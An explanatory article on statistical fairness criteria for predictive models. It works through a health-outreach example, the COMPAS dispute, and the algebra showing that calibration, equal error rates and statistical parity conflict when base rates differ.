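# Fairness criteria for predictive models: why equal error rates, calibration and parity conflict, and what follows for public health forecasts

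## Scores, thresholds, errors and base rates

Fairness criteria for predictive models are statistical conditions that a model must meet to count as treating groups of people alike. A predictive model uses what an organisation knows about a person or place to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting, a defendant committing another crime, a patient falling ill or infections surging in a county. Banks, courts and health departments act on these estimates. The estimates are often wrong, and the errors can fall more heavily on one race, sex or region than on another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to determine when this makes a model unfair, drawing on computer science, statistics, law and philosophy.

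Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, counted more than twenty notions of fairness from the previous few years and found no clear agreement on which to use where. Most of the debate concerns a handful of them, including the requirements that a model err equally often for each group, that its scores mean the same thing in each group, and that it select the same share of each group. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a useful but imperfect model cannot meet all three requirements at once.

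Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. A single criterion may have four or five names. The terms are easiest to define through an example with round numbers.

### The outreach example

A hypothetical health department phones people at risk of a disease and offers them a check-up. A model gives each person a score, its estimate of the probability that the person will fall ill. The department serves two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, and its information is so coarse that the model produces only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. In group A, 600 people score 0.6 and 400 score 0.1. In group B, 200 people score 0.6 and 800 score 0.1. The scores are exactly right in both groups, so 60% of the people who score 0.6 fall ill, as do 10% of those who score 0.1.

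To turn scores into decisions, the department needs a threshold, and it flags anyone who scores above it. Here the threshold is 0.5, so everyone at 0.6 gets a call and nobody at 0.1 does. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest wrong guesses overall, and that it should be higher if false alarms do much more harm than missed cases. An untreated illness does more harm than an unnecessary phone call, so a real department might well choose a lower threshold. In this example, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 has the same effect.

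We also assume for simplicity that the calls bring treatment forward but do not change who falls ill. The standard definitions similarly assume that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome, but *Classification* points out that real programmes often violate this assumption.

Comparing the flags with what later happens sorts each group into four cells.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
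|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ill | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Stays well | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ill | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Stays well | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Flagged people who fall ill are true positives, and flagged people who stay well are false positives. People who fall ill without a flag are false negatives, or missed cases, and the rest are true negatives. Every measure in the fairness debate is a ratio of these counts, and most of the confusion comes from the choice of denominator.

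| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | All who fall ill, by everyone | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Share flagged | All flagged, by everyone | 600/1,000 = 60% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | False positives, by all who stay well | 240/600 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | Missed cases, by all who fall ill | 40/400 = 10% | 80/200 = 40% |
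| Positive predictive value | True positives, by all flagged | 360/600 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |

People who get a call are equally likely to fall ill in both groups. But among people who will fall ill, 40% in group B get no call, compared with 10% in group A. Because the call is a benefit, group B has the obvious grievance. If the flag led to something unpleasant, such as detention, group A would have the grievance with the same numbers, because 40% of its members who stay well would be subjected to it needlessly.

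### The criteria

Each criterion requires some probability to be the same in both groups, but the criteria differ in which people they compare. Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, S is the score, and t is the threshold. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among the cases where Z holds.

A model has **equal error rates** across groups if it flags the same share of each group's members who do not have the outcome and misses the same share of those who do.

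P(S > t | Y = 0, A) = P(S > t | Y = 0, B)

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, A) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, B)

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, called this error rate balance; other writers call it equalized odds or separation. The outreach example fails this criterion because the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B, and the false negative rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a related criterion that needs no threshold. It requires both groups to have the same average score among people without the outcome ("balance for the negative class") and the same average score among people with it ("balance for the positive class"). The example fails that too, since those who stay well average 0.30 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and those who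 fall ill average 0.55 and 0.40.

The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait who are wrongly predicted to have it. *Classification* and Chouldechova's paper both use this standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead describes the denominator as everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives one minus the positive predictive value. In the outreach example, that quantity is 40% in both groups, so treating it as the false positive rate would make the rates look equal and hide half of the conflict.

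**Calibration within groups.** In each group, the outcome occurs for a share s of the people who receive score s.

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

The outreach example meets this by construction. Chouldechova's version omits the final "= s" and requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability in both groups. This weaker form is appropriate when the score is a grade from 1 to 10 rather than a probability. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) calls calibration a very weak requirement that some systems still violate.

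**Predictive parity.** The positive predictive value is the same in each group, so that a flag is equally good evidence whoever receives it.

P(Y = 1 | S > t, A) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, B)

The example also meets this condition, since 60% of flagged people fall ill in either group. It meets the matching condition for people without a flag too, as 10% of them fall ill in either group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats these two conditions as relaxed forms of a broader criterion, sufficiency, which some authors call conditional use accuracy equality.

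A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the criterion resembles calibration with a threshold added and people often use the two names interchangeably. If the department lowers its threshold to 0.05, everyone gets a call and the positive predictive value equals the base rate, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The scores have not changed and are still calibrated, but a larger share of the people flagged in group A have high scores. Calibration guarantees predictive parity if the scores above the threshold are distributed alike in the two groups, as the Carnegie Mellon University lecture shows. This condition holds at a threshold of 0.5, because every flagged person scores 0.6.

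**Statistical parity.** The same share of each group is flagged.

P(S > t | A) = P(S > t | B)

Statistical parity is also called demographic parity or independence. The example fails this criterion, at 60% for one group and 20% for the other. The formula does not include Y, so one can check statistical parity without knowing who fell ill. A model can therefore pass without predicting anything. In the same lecture, a hypothetical judge rolls a twenty-sided die for each defendant and releases the defendant unless it lands on 1. This judge's decisions satisfy statistical parity and also have equal error rates, with a false negative rate of 95% for every group.

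The outreach example satisfies calibration within groups and predictive parity but violates equal error rates and statistical parity. Nobody designed the model to disfavour anyone, and its scores contain no mistakes. Whether it is fair depends on which criterion in the table one applies, and a public dispute broke out over almost exactly this question in 2016.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe developed it, and courts in several American states have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the software and claimed in the headline that it was biased against black people.

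ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its guide that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Their data covered 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

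| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

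The errors follow the same pattern as in the outreach example, with smaller gaps. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk, while COMPAS rated almost half of white reoffenders low risk. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for these errors, and *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) identifies equalized odds as the formal statement of that criticism.

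Northpointe answered that the tool was fair because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, and then misdescribed its own strongest figure. It wrote that 45% of black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. The 45% is 805 out of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend. Among the 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, those 805 make up only 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the disparity on that measure is reversed.

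A sharper attack came from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that the accepted test for bias, borrowed from educational and psychological testing, is whether a given score goes with the same rate of reoffending in each group. On a subset of 5,278 defendants they found that it roughly did:

| COMPAS risk level | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
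|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Once the regression included the COMPAS grade, race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. The difference of six percentage points in the low category is not negligible, but the results are still decent evidence of calibration in the weaker sense.

The other objections from Flores and colleagues do less to weaken the finding on error rates. They objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial. That bears more on Broward County's use of the tool than on which defendants its errors affected. They also objected that ProPublica had combined the medium and high risk categories. When they redid the count with only the high category flagged, false positive rates were 14% for black defendants and 5% for white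 defendants, and false negative rates were 62% and 80%, respectively. The rates changed considerably, but both gaps remained in the direction ProPublica had found.

Chouldechova then ran all of these tests on the same 6,150 defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's threshold and every higher one. But its false positive and false negative rates differed between black and white defendants across the whole range of thresholds. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk score that white defendants had. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times. Her central point was that, because the two groups reoffended at different rates (51% and 39%), an instrument with predictive parity had to differ between them in at least one error rate.

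Each side had therefore measured something correctly. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician whom ProPublica consulted, said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge sees the score but does not know the outcome, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how often the tool labels such people dangerous.

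Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a flaw in the data that had gone unnoticed for three years. ProPublica had kept defendants if it could follow them for two years or if they reoffended within two years. Anyone screened after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the file only by reoffending, and 998 people did. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for black and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values to 55% and 49%. False positive rates do not change, because they involve only people who did not reoffend, and false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's result therefore holds after the correction, but Northpointe's weakens slightly because the gap in predictive value widens from about four points to about six.

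Published base rates for these defendants also vary for other reasons. Flores and colleagues report 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in their subset, while Morgan and Pass quote 56% and 42%. In every version, the rate is 12 to 14 points higher for black defendants, and the conflict between the criteria requires only that the rates differ.

A decade on, a common view, stated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right but were measuring different things. Cofone and Khern-Am-Nuai dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). They applied causal methods to ProPublica's data and concluded that race itself raises COMPAS scores and does not merely correlate with them. They also reject the base rates on which Northpointe's defence relies, arguing that there are reliable figures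 for whom the police arrest but not for who commits crimes.

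## Why the criteria cannot all hold together

Doubts about arrest records affect how far the COMPAS figures can be trusted, but the criteria would still conflict if the records were accurate, because the conflict is arithmetic. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that their definitions of a fair test could not all hold at once. The COMPAS dispute prompted new proofs, most of which need only school algebra. In the proofs below, cases are people for whom the outcome occurs, and non-cases are everyone else.

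### Predictive parity against equal error rates

Chouldechova derived the conflict from one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people there are pN cases, and the model flags all but the share FNR of them:

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive:

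false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N non-cases. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the outreach example, group A has a base rate of 40%, a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 10%, so its false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 40%. For group B the equation gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%, and both false positive rates match the counts.

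The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of cases per non-case, which is 2/3 in group A and 1/4 in group B. If a model had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate in both groups, each of the other two factors would also be the same in both groups. The false positive rate in group A would then be 2/3 ÷ 1/4, or about 2.7, times the rate in group B. Another model that met both conditions could lower both false positive rates, but it could not change their ratio, which depends only on the base rates.

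Different base rates made some imbalance between the groups unavoidable, but the equation does not fix its size. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value for black defendants, and 1.38 because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

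Two groups with different base rates can still have equal PPV and equal error rates if every flag is correct, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) gives an example with seven people. One group has three members and the other has four, and each includes two cases. The model flags only one case in each group, so both groups have a false negative rate of 50% and no false positives. Among the people without a flag, however, one in two is a case in the first group and one in three in the second. If this proportion must also be equal across groups and the base rates differ, the only models left are one that is right about everybody and one that is wrong about everybody.

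### Calibration against equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. It covers calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have equal average scores among non-cases and equal average scores among cases.

Take a group of N people with k cases, and let x be the average score of its non-cases and y the average score of its cases. The scores of the whole group add up to (N − k)x + ky. If the scores are calibrated, this total must equal k. Among 100 people who score 0.6, for example, the scores add up to 60 and there are 60 cases. The same holds at every other score, so it holds for the group as a whole:

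(N − k)x + ky = k

For the two groups in the outreach example, this gives

600x + 400y = 400 (group A)

800x + 200y = 200 (group B)

The actual averages satisfy each group's equation. Group A has x = 0.30 and y = 0.55, and 180 + 220 = 400. Group B has x = 0.15 and y = 0.40, and 120 + 80 = 200. But the other two conditions require the same x and y to solve both equations. The first equation simplifies to 3x + 2y = 2, and the second to y = 1 − 4x. Substituting the second into the first gives 3x + 2 − 8x = 2, so x = 0 and y = 1. Because scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, these averages require perfect prediction, with every non-case scoring exactly 0 and every case exactly 1.

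The same reasoning works for any two groups. Each equation describes a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1, with a slope that depends only on the base rate. If two groups have different base rates, their lines meet only at that point. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and other solutions exist. One of them, giving everybody the base rate as a score, is useless even though it meets all three conditions.

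The proof applies whether the scores come from software or a judge's private estimates, and whether or not a model uses group membership. It also applies when the scorer knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts, as in the outreach example. More data helps only to the extent that it brings predictions closer to certainty.

A little more algebra gives the size of the conflict. Let D = y − x, the difference between the average scores of cases and non-cases, which measures how well the score separates them. Substituting y = x + D into the equation and dividing by N gives

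x = p × (1 − D)

When a calibrated score separates cases from non-cases equally well in both groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is the base-rate gap multiplied by 1 − D, for cases and non-cases alike. In the outreach example, D is 0.25 in both groups and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the gap is 20 × 0.75 = 15 points. Non-cases, for instance, average 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 in group A and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 in group B. To cut the gap to 5 points, the department would need D = 0.75, which few models of human health or behaviour reach. At that level, cases would average 0.85 in group A and 0.80 in group B, and non-cases 0.10 and 0.05.

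Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result, that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. If all three conditions hold to within a small margin ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

### Calibrated models as two lines

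*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents the proof as a graph that also shows what remains possible. Each group is a point. Its horizontal position is x, the average score of the non-cases, which measures false positive error. Its vertical position is 1 − y, the average amount by which the cases' scores fall short of 1, which measures false negative error. A perfect model is at the origin, where both errors are zero.

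For a calibrated model, the equation from the last proof becomes

false negative cost = (1 − p)/p × false positive cost

This is a line through the origin with a slope of 1.5 for group A and 4 for group B. Group A's point is (0.30, 0.45) and group B's is (0.15, 0.60). Each line ends where the score carries no information and everyone is given their group's base rate, which is at (0.40, 0.60) for group A and (0.20, 0.80) for group B. If the groups had equal rates of both kinds of error, they would be at the same point, but the lines meet only at the origin.

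Within each group, a calibrated score's false positive and false negative costs rise or fall together along a line, so only the score's informativeness can vary. This leaves enough freedom to equalise one cost between the groups, or one weighted sum of the two costs. If a group's false positive cost is x, its false negative cost is 1.5x in group A and 4x in group B. When x is the same in both groups, the false negative costs are equal only if x is zero. Otherwise, calibration is compatible with at most one equal-cost condition.

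Equalising even one of the two error costs may be impractical or impossible if the score must stay calibrated. In the outreach example, group B has the higher false negative cost, at 0.60. If the department cannot improve its model for group B, it can equalise this cost only by making group A's score less informative. Group A's cost reaches 0.60 only at the end of its line, where the department ignores everything it knows about individuals in the group and scores them all 0.40. The department cannot equalise the false positive cost this way, because group B's cost would have to rise to 0.30 and its line stops at 0.20. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

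### Statistical parity against the other criteria

Equal error rates and statistical parity can hold together only if the flags are worthless. A model flags a share 1 − FNR of the cases and a share FPR of the non-cases, so

share flagged = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If both groups have the same error rates, only p differs between them. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

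share of A flagged − share of B flagged = (1 − FNR − FPR) × (base rate of A − base rate of B)

Statistical parity makes the left side of the equation zero. When the base rates differ, 1 − FNR must then equal FPR, so the model flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, as the judge with the twenty-sided die does.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes such a case. A hypothetical bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 younger workers, a tenth of whom would. In each group, it selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds exactly, but the selected applicants repay no more often than the rejected ones would. Many legal frameworks rely on statistical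 parity, and the paper recommends comparing the groups' base rates before using it.

The equation for the difference in shares comes from *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019), which also shows that equalising error rates takes a model part of the way to statistical parity. Suppose a model missed 25% of cases and flagged 25% of non-cases in both groups of the outreach example. It would flag 45% of group A and 35% of group B. This gap of 10 points is half the gap in base rates, because 1 − FNR − FPR is one half. The department's actual model flags 60% and 20%, a gap twice as large as the gap in base rates. If the error rates were only approximately equal, and each group's rates could deviate from the overall rates by up to a tenth of their value, the 10-point gap could become anything from 2 to 18 points.

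Statistical parity conflicts with calibration because the average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate. In the outreach example, the averages must be 0.40 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The two groups therefore cannot have the same distribution of scores, and no calibrated score can flag equal shares of them at every threshold, though it can at a particular one. Suppose the calibrated scores were 0.7 for half of group A, 0.3 for half of group B, and 0.1 for everyone else. With a threshold of 0.2, the department would call half of each group. But 70% of the people it called in group A would fall ill, compared with 30% in group B, so predictive parity would fail.

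Matsui Smola and Smola prove all three conflicts from a single equation and show that they differ in severity. When base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score has both equal error rates and calibration, and only an uninformative score has both equal error rates and statistical parity. No score combines calibration with statistical parity at every threshold. Even a perfect model fails statistical parity, since it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

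### Weaker conditions and longer checklists

Calibration constrains every score a model gives. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, examined whether equal error rates can be combined with base rate tracking, a looser condition that some philosophers prefer. Base rate tracking requires only that the difference between the average score and the base rate be the same in each group. Calibrated scores meet it because the difference is zero, but some badly calibrated scores meet it too. In one of the paper's examples, three people in one group all score 5/6 and two of them are cases, while three people in another group all score 1/2 and one of them is a case. Both averages are 1/6 above the group's base rate, so base rate tracking holds.

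It still conflicts with equal error rates. Let u be a group's false positive cost and v its false negative cost, as in the picture with two lines. The group's average score is (1 − p)u + p(1 − v), so

average score − p = u − p(u + v)

If u and v are the same in both groups, base rate tracking requires p(u + v) to be the same as well. This is possible only if the base rates are equal or if u + v is zero, which means the model is perfect. In the outreach example, u + v is 0.75 in both groups, and the right side is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0 for group A and 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0 for group B. Stewart and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the condition compares ratios of average score to base rate instead of differences. The conflict therefore arises even if we require only that a group's average score follow its base rate, rather than full calibration.

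Nielsen and Stewart found a condition, which they call Spanning, that is weak enough to be compatible with equal error rates. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. In the outreach example, the department could assign scores of 0.1 and 0.6 at random and still meet the condition, as long as each group received some of both. Nielsen and Stewart describe the condition as weak and do not claim that it is sufficient for fairness. It excludes little beyond gross errors, such as giving everyone in a group a score above the group's base rate.

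The criteria become harder to satisfy when a department cares about several groupings at once, such as race, sex, age and district. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, shows that removing a bias between groups under one classification can make it impossible to remove the same bias under another, even if small deviations are acceptable. A score can also be fair between races and between sexes but unfair to black women. A score that is calibrated for every possible grouping has to predict every outcome perfectly, because one possible grouping puts each person in a group of one, with a base rate of 0% or 100%.

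Fairness measures can also conflict when they are based on benefits rather than prediction errors. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) compares how much groups benefit when an agency distributes scarce help. It finds that measures which scale a group's benefit in different ways cannot all be equal across groups.

The broadest result so far, from *The Pokémon Theorem*, is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is free of differences between groups, even if the base rates are equal. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity between two groups. The share of a group above a threshold, for instance, is the average of a quantity that is 1 for people above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions,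 and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds if the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. An arrow of nonzero length can be at right angles to any finite number of directions, but the criterion that points along the arrow still fails. Similarly, two sets of scores can have the same mean but different spreads, or the same mean and spread but different tails.

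This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the theorem's standard requires the groups' data to be identical, which is far stricter than any criterion in the debate. The criterion that fails may also compare something nobody has a reason to equalise. A short, well-chosen list of criteria can leave very little difference between the groups. On COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best criteria was already too small to measure. The theorem also gives little information about how quickly a longer list forces a calibrated score towards perfection. Matsui Smola and Smola show that once such a score meets the m best criteria for equal error rates, its average distance from the outcome is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × base-rate gap). With base rates 20 points apart, this bound drops below 0.5 only after about 100 criteria. The average distances in the outreach example are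 already below that, at 0.36 and 0.24.

### The ways out

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller trace the conflict to the background conditions of imperfect prediction and unequal base rates. Changing either would in principle resolve it.

Perfect prediction is unrealistic when the outcome depends partly on chance or on unrecorded facts. Even when a perfect rule exists, a model still has to learn it from data. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that no method of learning from a finite sample can guarantee small disparities on every task that has a perfect solution. A model can do well overall but badly on small groups because they supply few examples. The proof covers the worst case, and particular tasks may be much easier.

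Equal base rates are more common, and an analyst can check for them in minutes. Unequal base rates can also become equal. If vaccination reduced illness in group A to the level in group B, this obstacle would disappear. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria but do not guarantee it. Suppose both groups had a base rate of 20%, but the score separated cases from non-cases better in group B, with D = 0.50 against 0.25 in group A. Non-cases would then have an average score of 0.15 in group A and 0.10 in group B, even though the score was calibrated in both.

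The most practical response is to satisfy the criteria approximately. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that relaxing the criteria slightly lets many models satisfy seemingly incompatible ones. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, had already built a procedure that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to satisfying statistical parity, equal error rates and predictive parity together, and reported little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites such work as evidence that the trade-offs are often smaller in practice than the impossibility theorems suggest.

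Chouldechova's equation shows why this result is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Each row below assumes that both groups have the same positive predictive value and a false negative rate of 25%.

| Base rates of A and B | Positive predictive value | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
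| 40% and 20% | 60% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 20.8 points |
| 25% and 20% | 60% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 4.2 points |
| 40% and 20% | 90% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.5 points |

A department that tolerated gaps of 5 points would face no conflict in the second row, where base rates are close, or in the third, where flags are very reliable, but it would still face one in the first. Spreading the inequality over all three measures would reduce that conflict without removing it. If flags were 5 points more reliable in group A and the share of cases missed were 5 points higher there, the false positive rates would still differ by about 15 points. Tolerating small gaps therefore avoids the conflict when base rates are close or prediction is good. These conditions are approximate versions of the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues identified.

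Whether a gap counts as small also depends on how one measures it. In the third row, as in the first, non-cases in group A are still 2.7 times as likely to be false positives as non-cases in group B. Than argues for ratios because a small difference between two low rates can hide a disproportionate burden. Bell's result is much less reassuring if gaps are measured as ratios.

Still, real models often violate the criteria far more than the mathematics requires. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in shares flagged plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least (1 − FNR − FPR) × the base-rate gap. For the outreach model, this minimum is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points, but the actual gaps are 40 and 30 points, a total of 70. The impossibility theorems alone do not make the other 60 points unavoidable, though the department may not be able to get near the minimum with the data it has.

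Another response is to require calibration of the scores but equal error rates of the decisions based on them, a proposal by Reich and Vijaykumar that Stewart and colleagues mention. A department could publish calibrated scores and then use a different rule in each group for deciding whom to call. This is consistent, but it gives up predictive parity. With a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 25% in both groups, 67% of the people flagged in group A would fall ill, compared with 43% in group B. The proposal therefore suits an organisation that wants scores that match observed rates of illness, but not one that wants every flag to be equally good evidence.

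Beigang (2023), in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* and the article *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes applying the criteria to matched groups. In matching, a method from causal inference, researchers pair members of different groups who are alike in the relevant respects. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe this as a conceptual argument that matching reduces the trade-off between equal error rates and predictive parity.

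In the outreach example, we can assume that people with the same score are alike in every relevant respect, and pair as many members of group A as possible with members of group B who have the same score. This gives 200 pairs who score 0.6 and 400 pairs who score 0.1. Among the 600 matched people in each group, 160 fall ill, so the base rates are equal. In both groups, the false positive rate is 80/440, or 18%, the false negative rate is 25%, and the positive predictive value is 60%. The department calls a third of each group. Every criterion therefore holds among the matched people, although the model and its decisions have not changed.

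The objection is that the matched people do not represent everyone the department serves. The comparison leaves out 400 members of group A who score 0.6 and 400 members of group B who score 0.1. These 800 people account for the difference between the groups. Leaving them out excludes 160 of the 240 false positives in group A and 40 of the 80 missed cases in group B. Among people who will fall ill, those in group B are still much less likely to get a call than those in group A.

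Matching can show that the model treats similar people similarly, but someone has to decide which similarities count. If group A is poorer, and poverty leads to the symptoms that raise its members' scores, then a comparison matched on symptoms leaves out a difference that comes from belonging to the group. Some people will consider this a legitimate adjustment because the symptoms do predict illness. Others will say it hides the disadvantage that the audit was meant to find.

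## The case for equal error rates

In the outreach example, the health department calls 90% of the people in group A who will fall ill, but only 60% of those in group B. Supporters of equal error rates think this gap matters morally even though the scores are accurate. They give several reasons, some much stronger than others, which lead to different advice for the department.

### Equal chances for people with the same outcome

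The simplest reason for equal error rates is that a decision should depend on what is true of a person. Someone who is going to fall ill needs a call, and a borrower who would repay merits the loan. Two people with the same outcome should have the same chance of getting the right decision, whatever group they belong to.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) turned this idea into two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. Equal opportunity compares only the people who merit the benefit. A lender satisfies it by approving the same share of each group's borrowers who would repay, however it treats those who would default. For the health department, equal opportunity means equal false negative rates, because the call is a benefit and only people who will fall ill need it.

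Equalized odds and equal opportunity always allow perfect prediction, unlike statistical parity. A bank could also satisfy statistical parity by lending to qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on the second group. Equal opportunity rules it out because the bank would reject a larger share of the second group's qualified applicants.

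The argument is weaker than it looks as a claim about individuals, because nobody in group A has a 90% chance of a call. People who score 0.6 are certain to get one, and people who score 0.1 are certain not to. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, accept that equal error rates leave individuals with very different chances, and they defend a principle about groups instead. Their principle is that people who are equal in whatever justifies a benefit should have the same expected benefit, whichever socially salient group they belong to. A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it affects how people treat each other in many areas of life, as race and sex do.

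They support this mainly with an intuition. If courts convicted 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, that would seem unfair even if the cause was not race itself but something firmly associated with it. The principle leads to equal error rates only when the actual outcome justifies the treatment and the decision itself does the good or harm. In an example from Loi and colleagues, a city offers cash to keep children in school, and the children who would otherwise drop out should get it. The outreach calls are a similar case. In many other settings the principle supports neither equal error rates nor equally reliable predictions.

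### Making the decision maker pay for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues also argue from incentives. A lender that maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and the group's good borrowers suffer as a result. If the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, it must lend more freely in the group it assesses poorly and bear the losses from extra defaults. It can then reduce those losses by collecting better data, which the borrowers cannot do.

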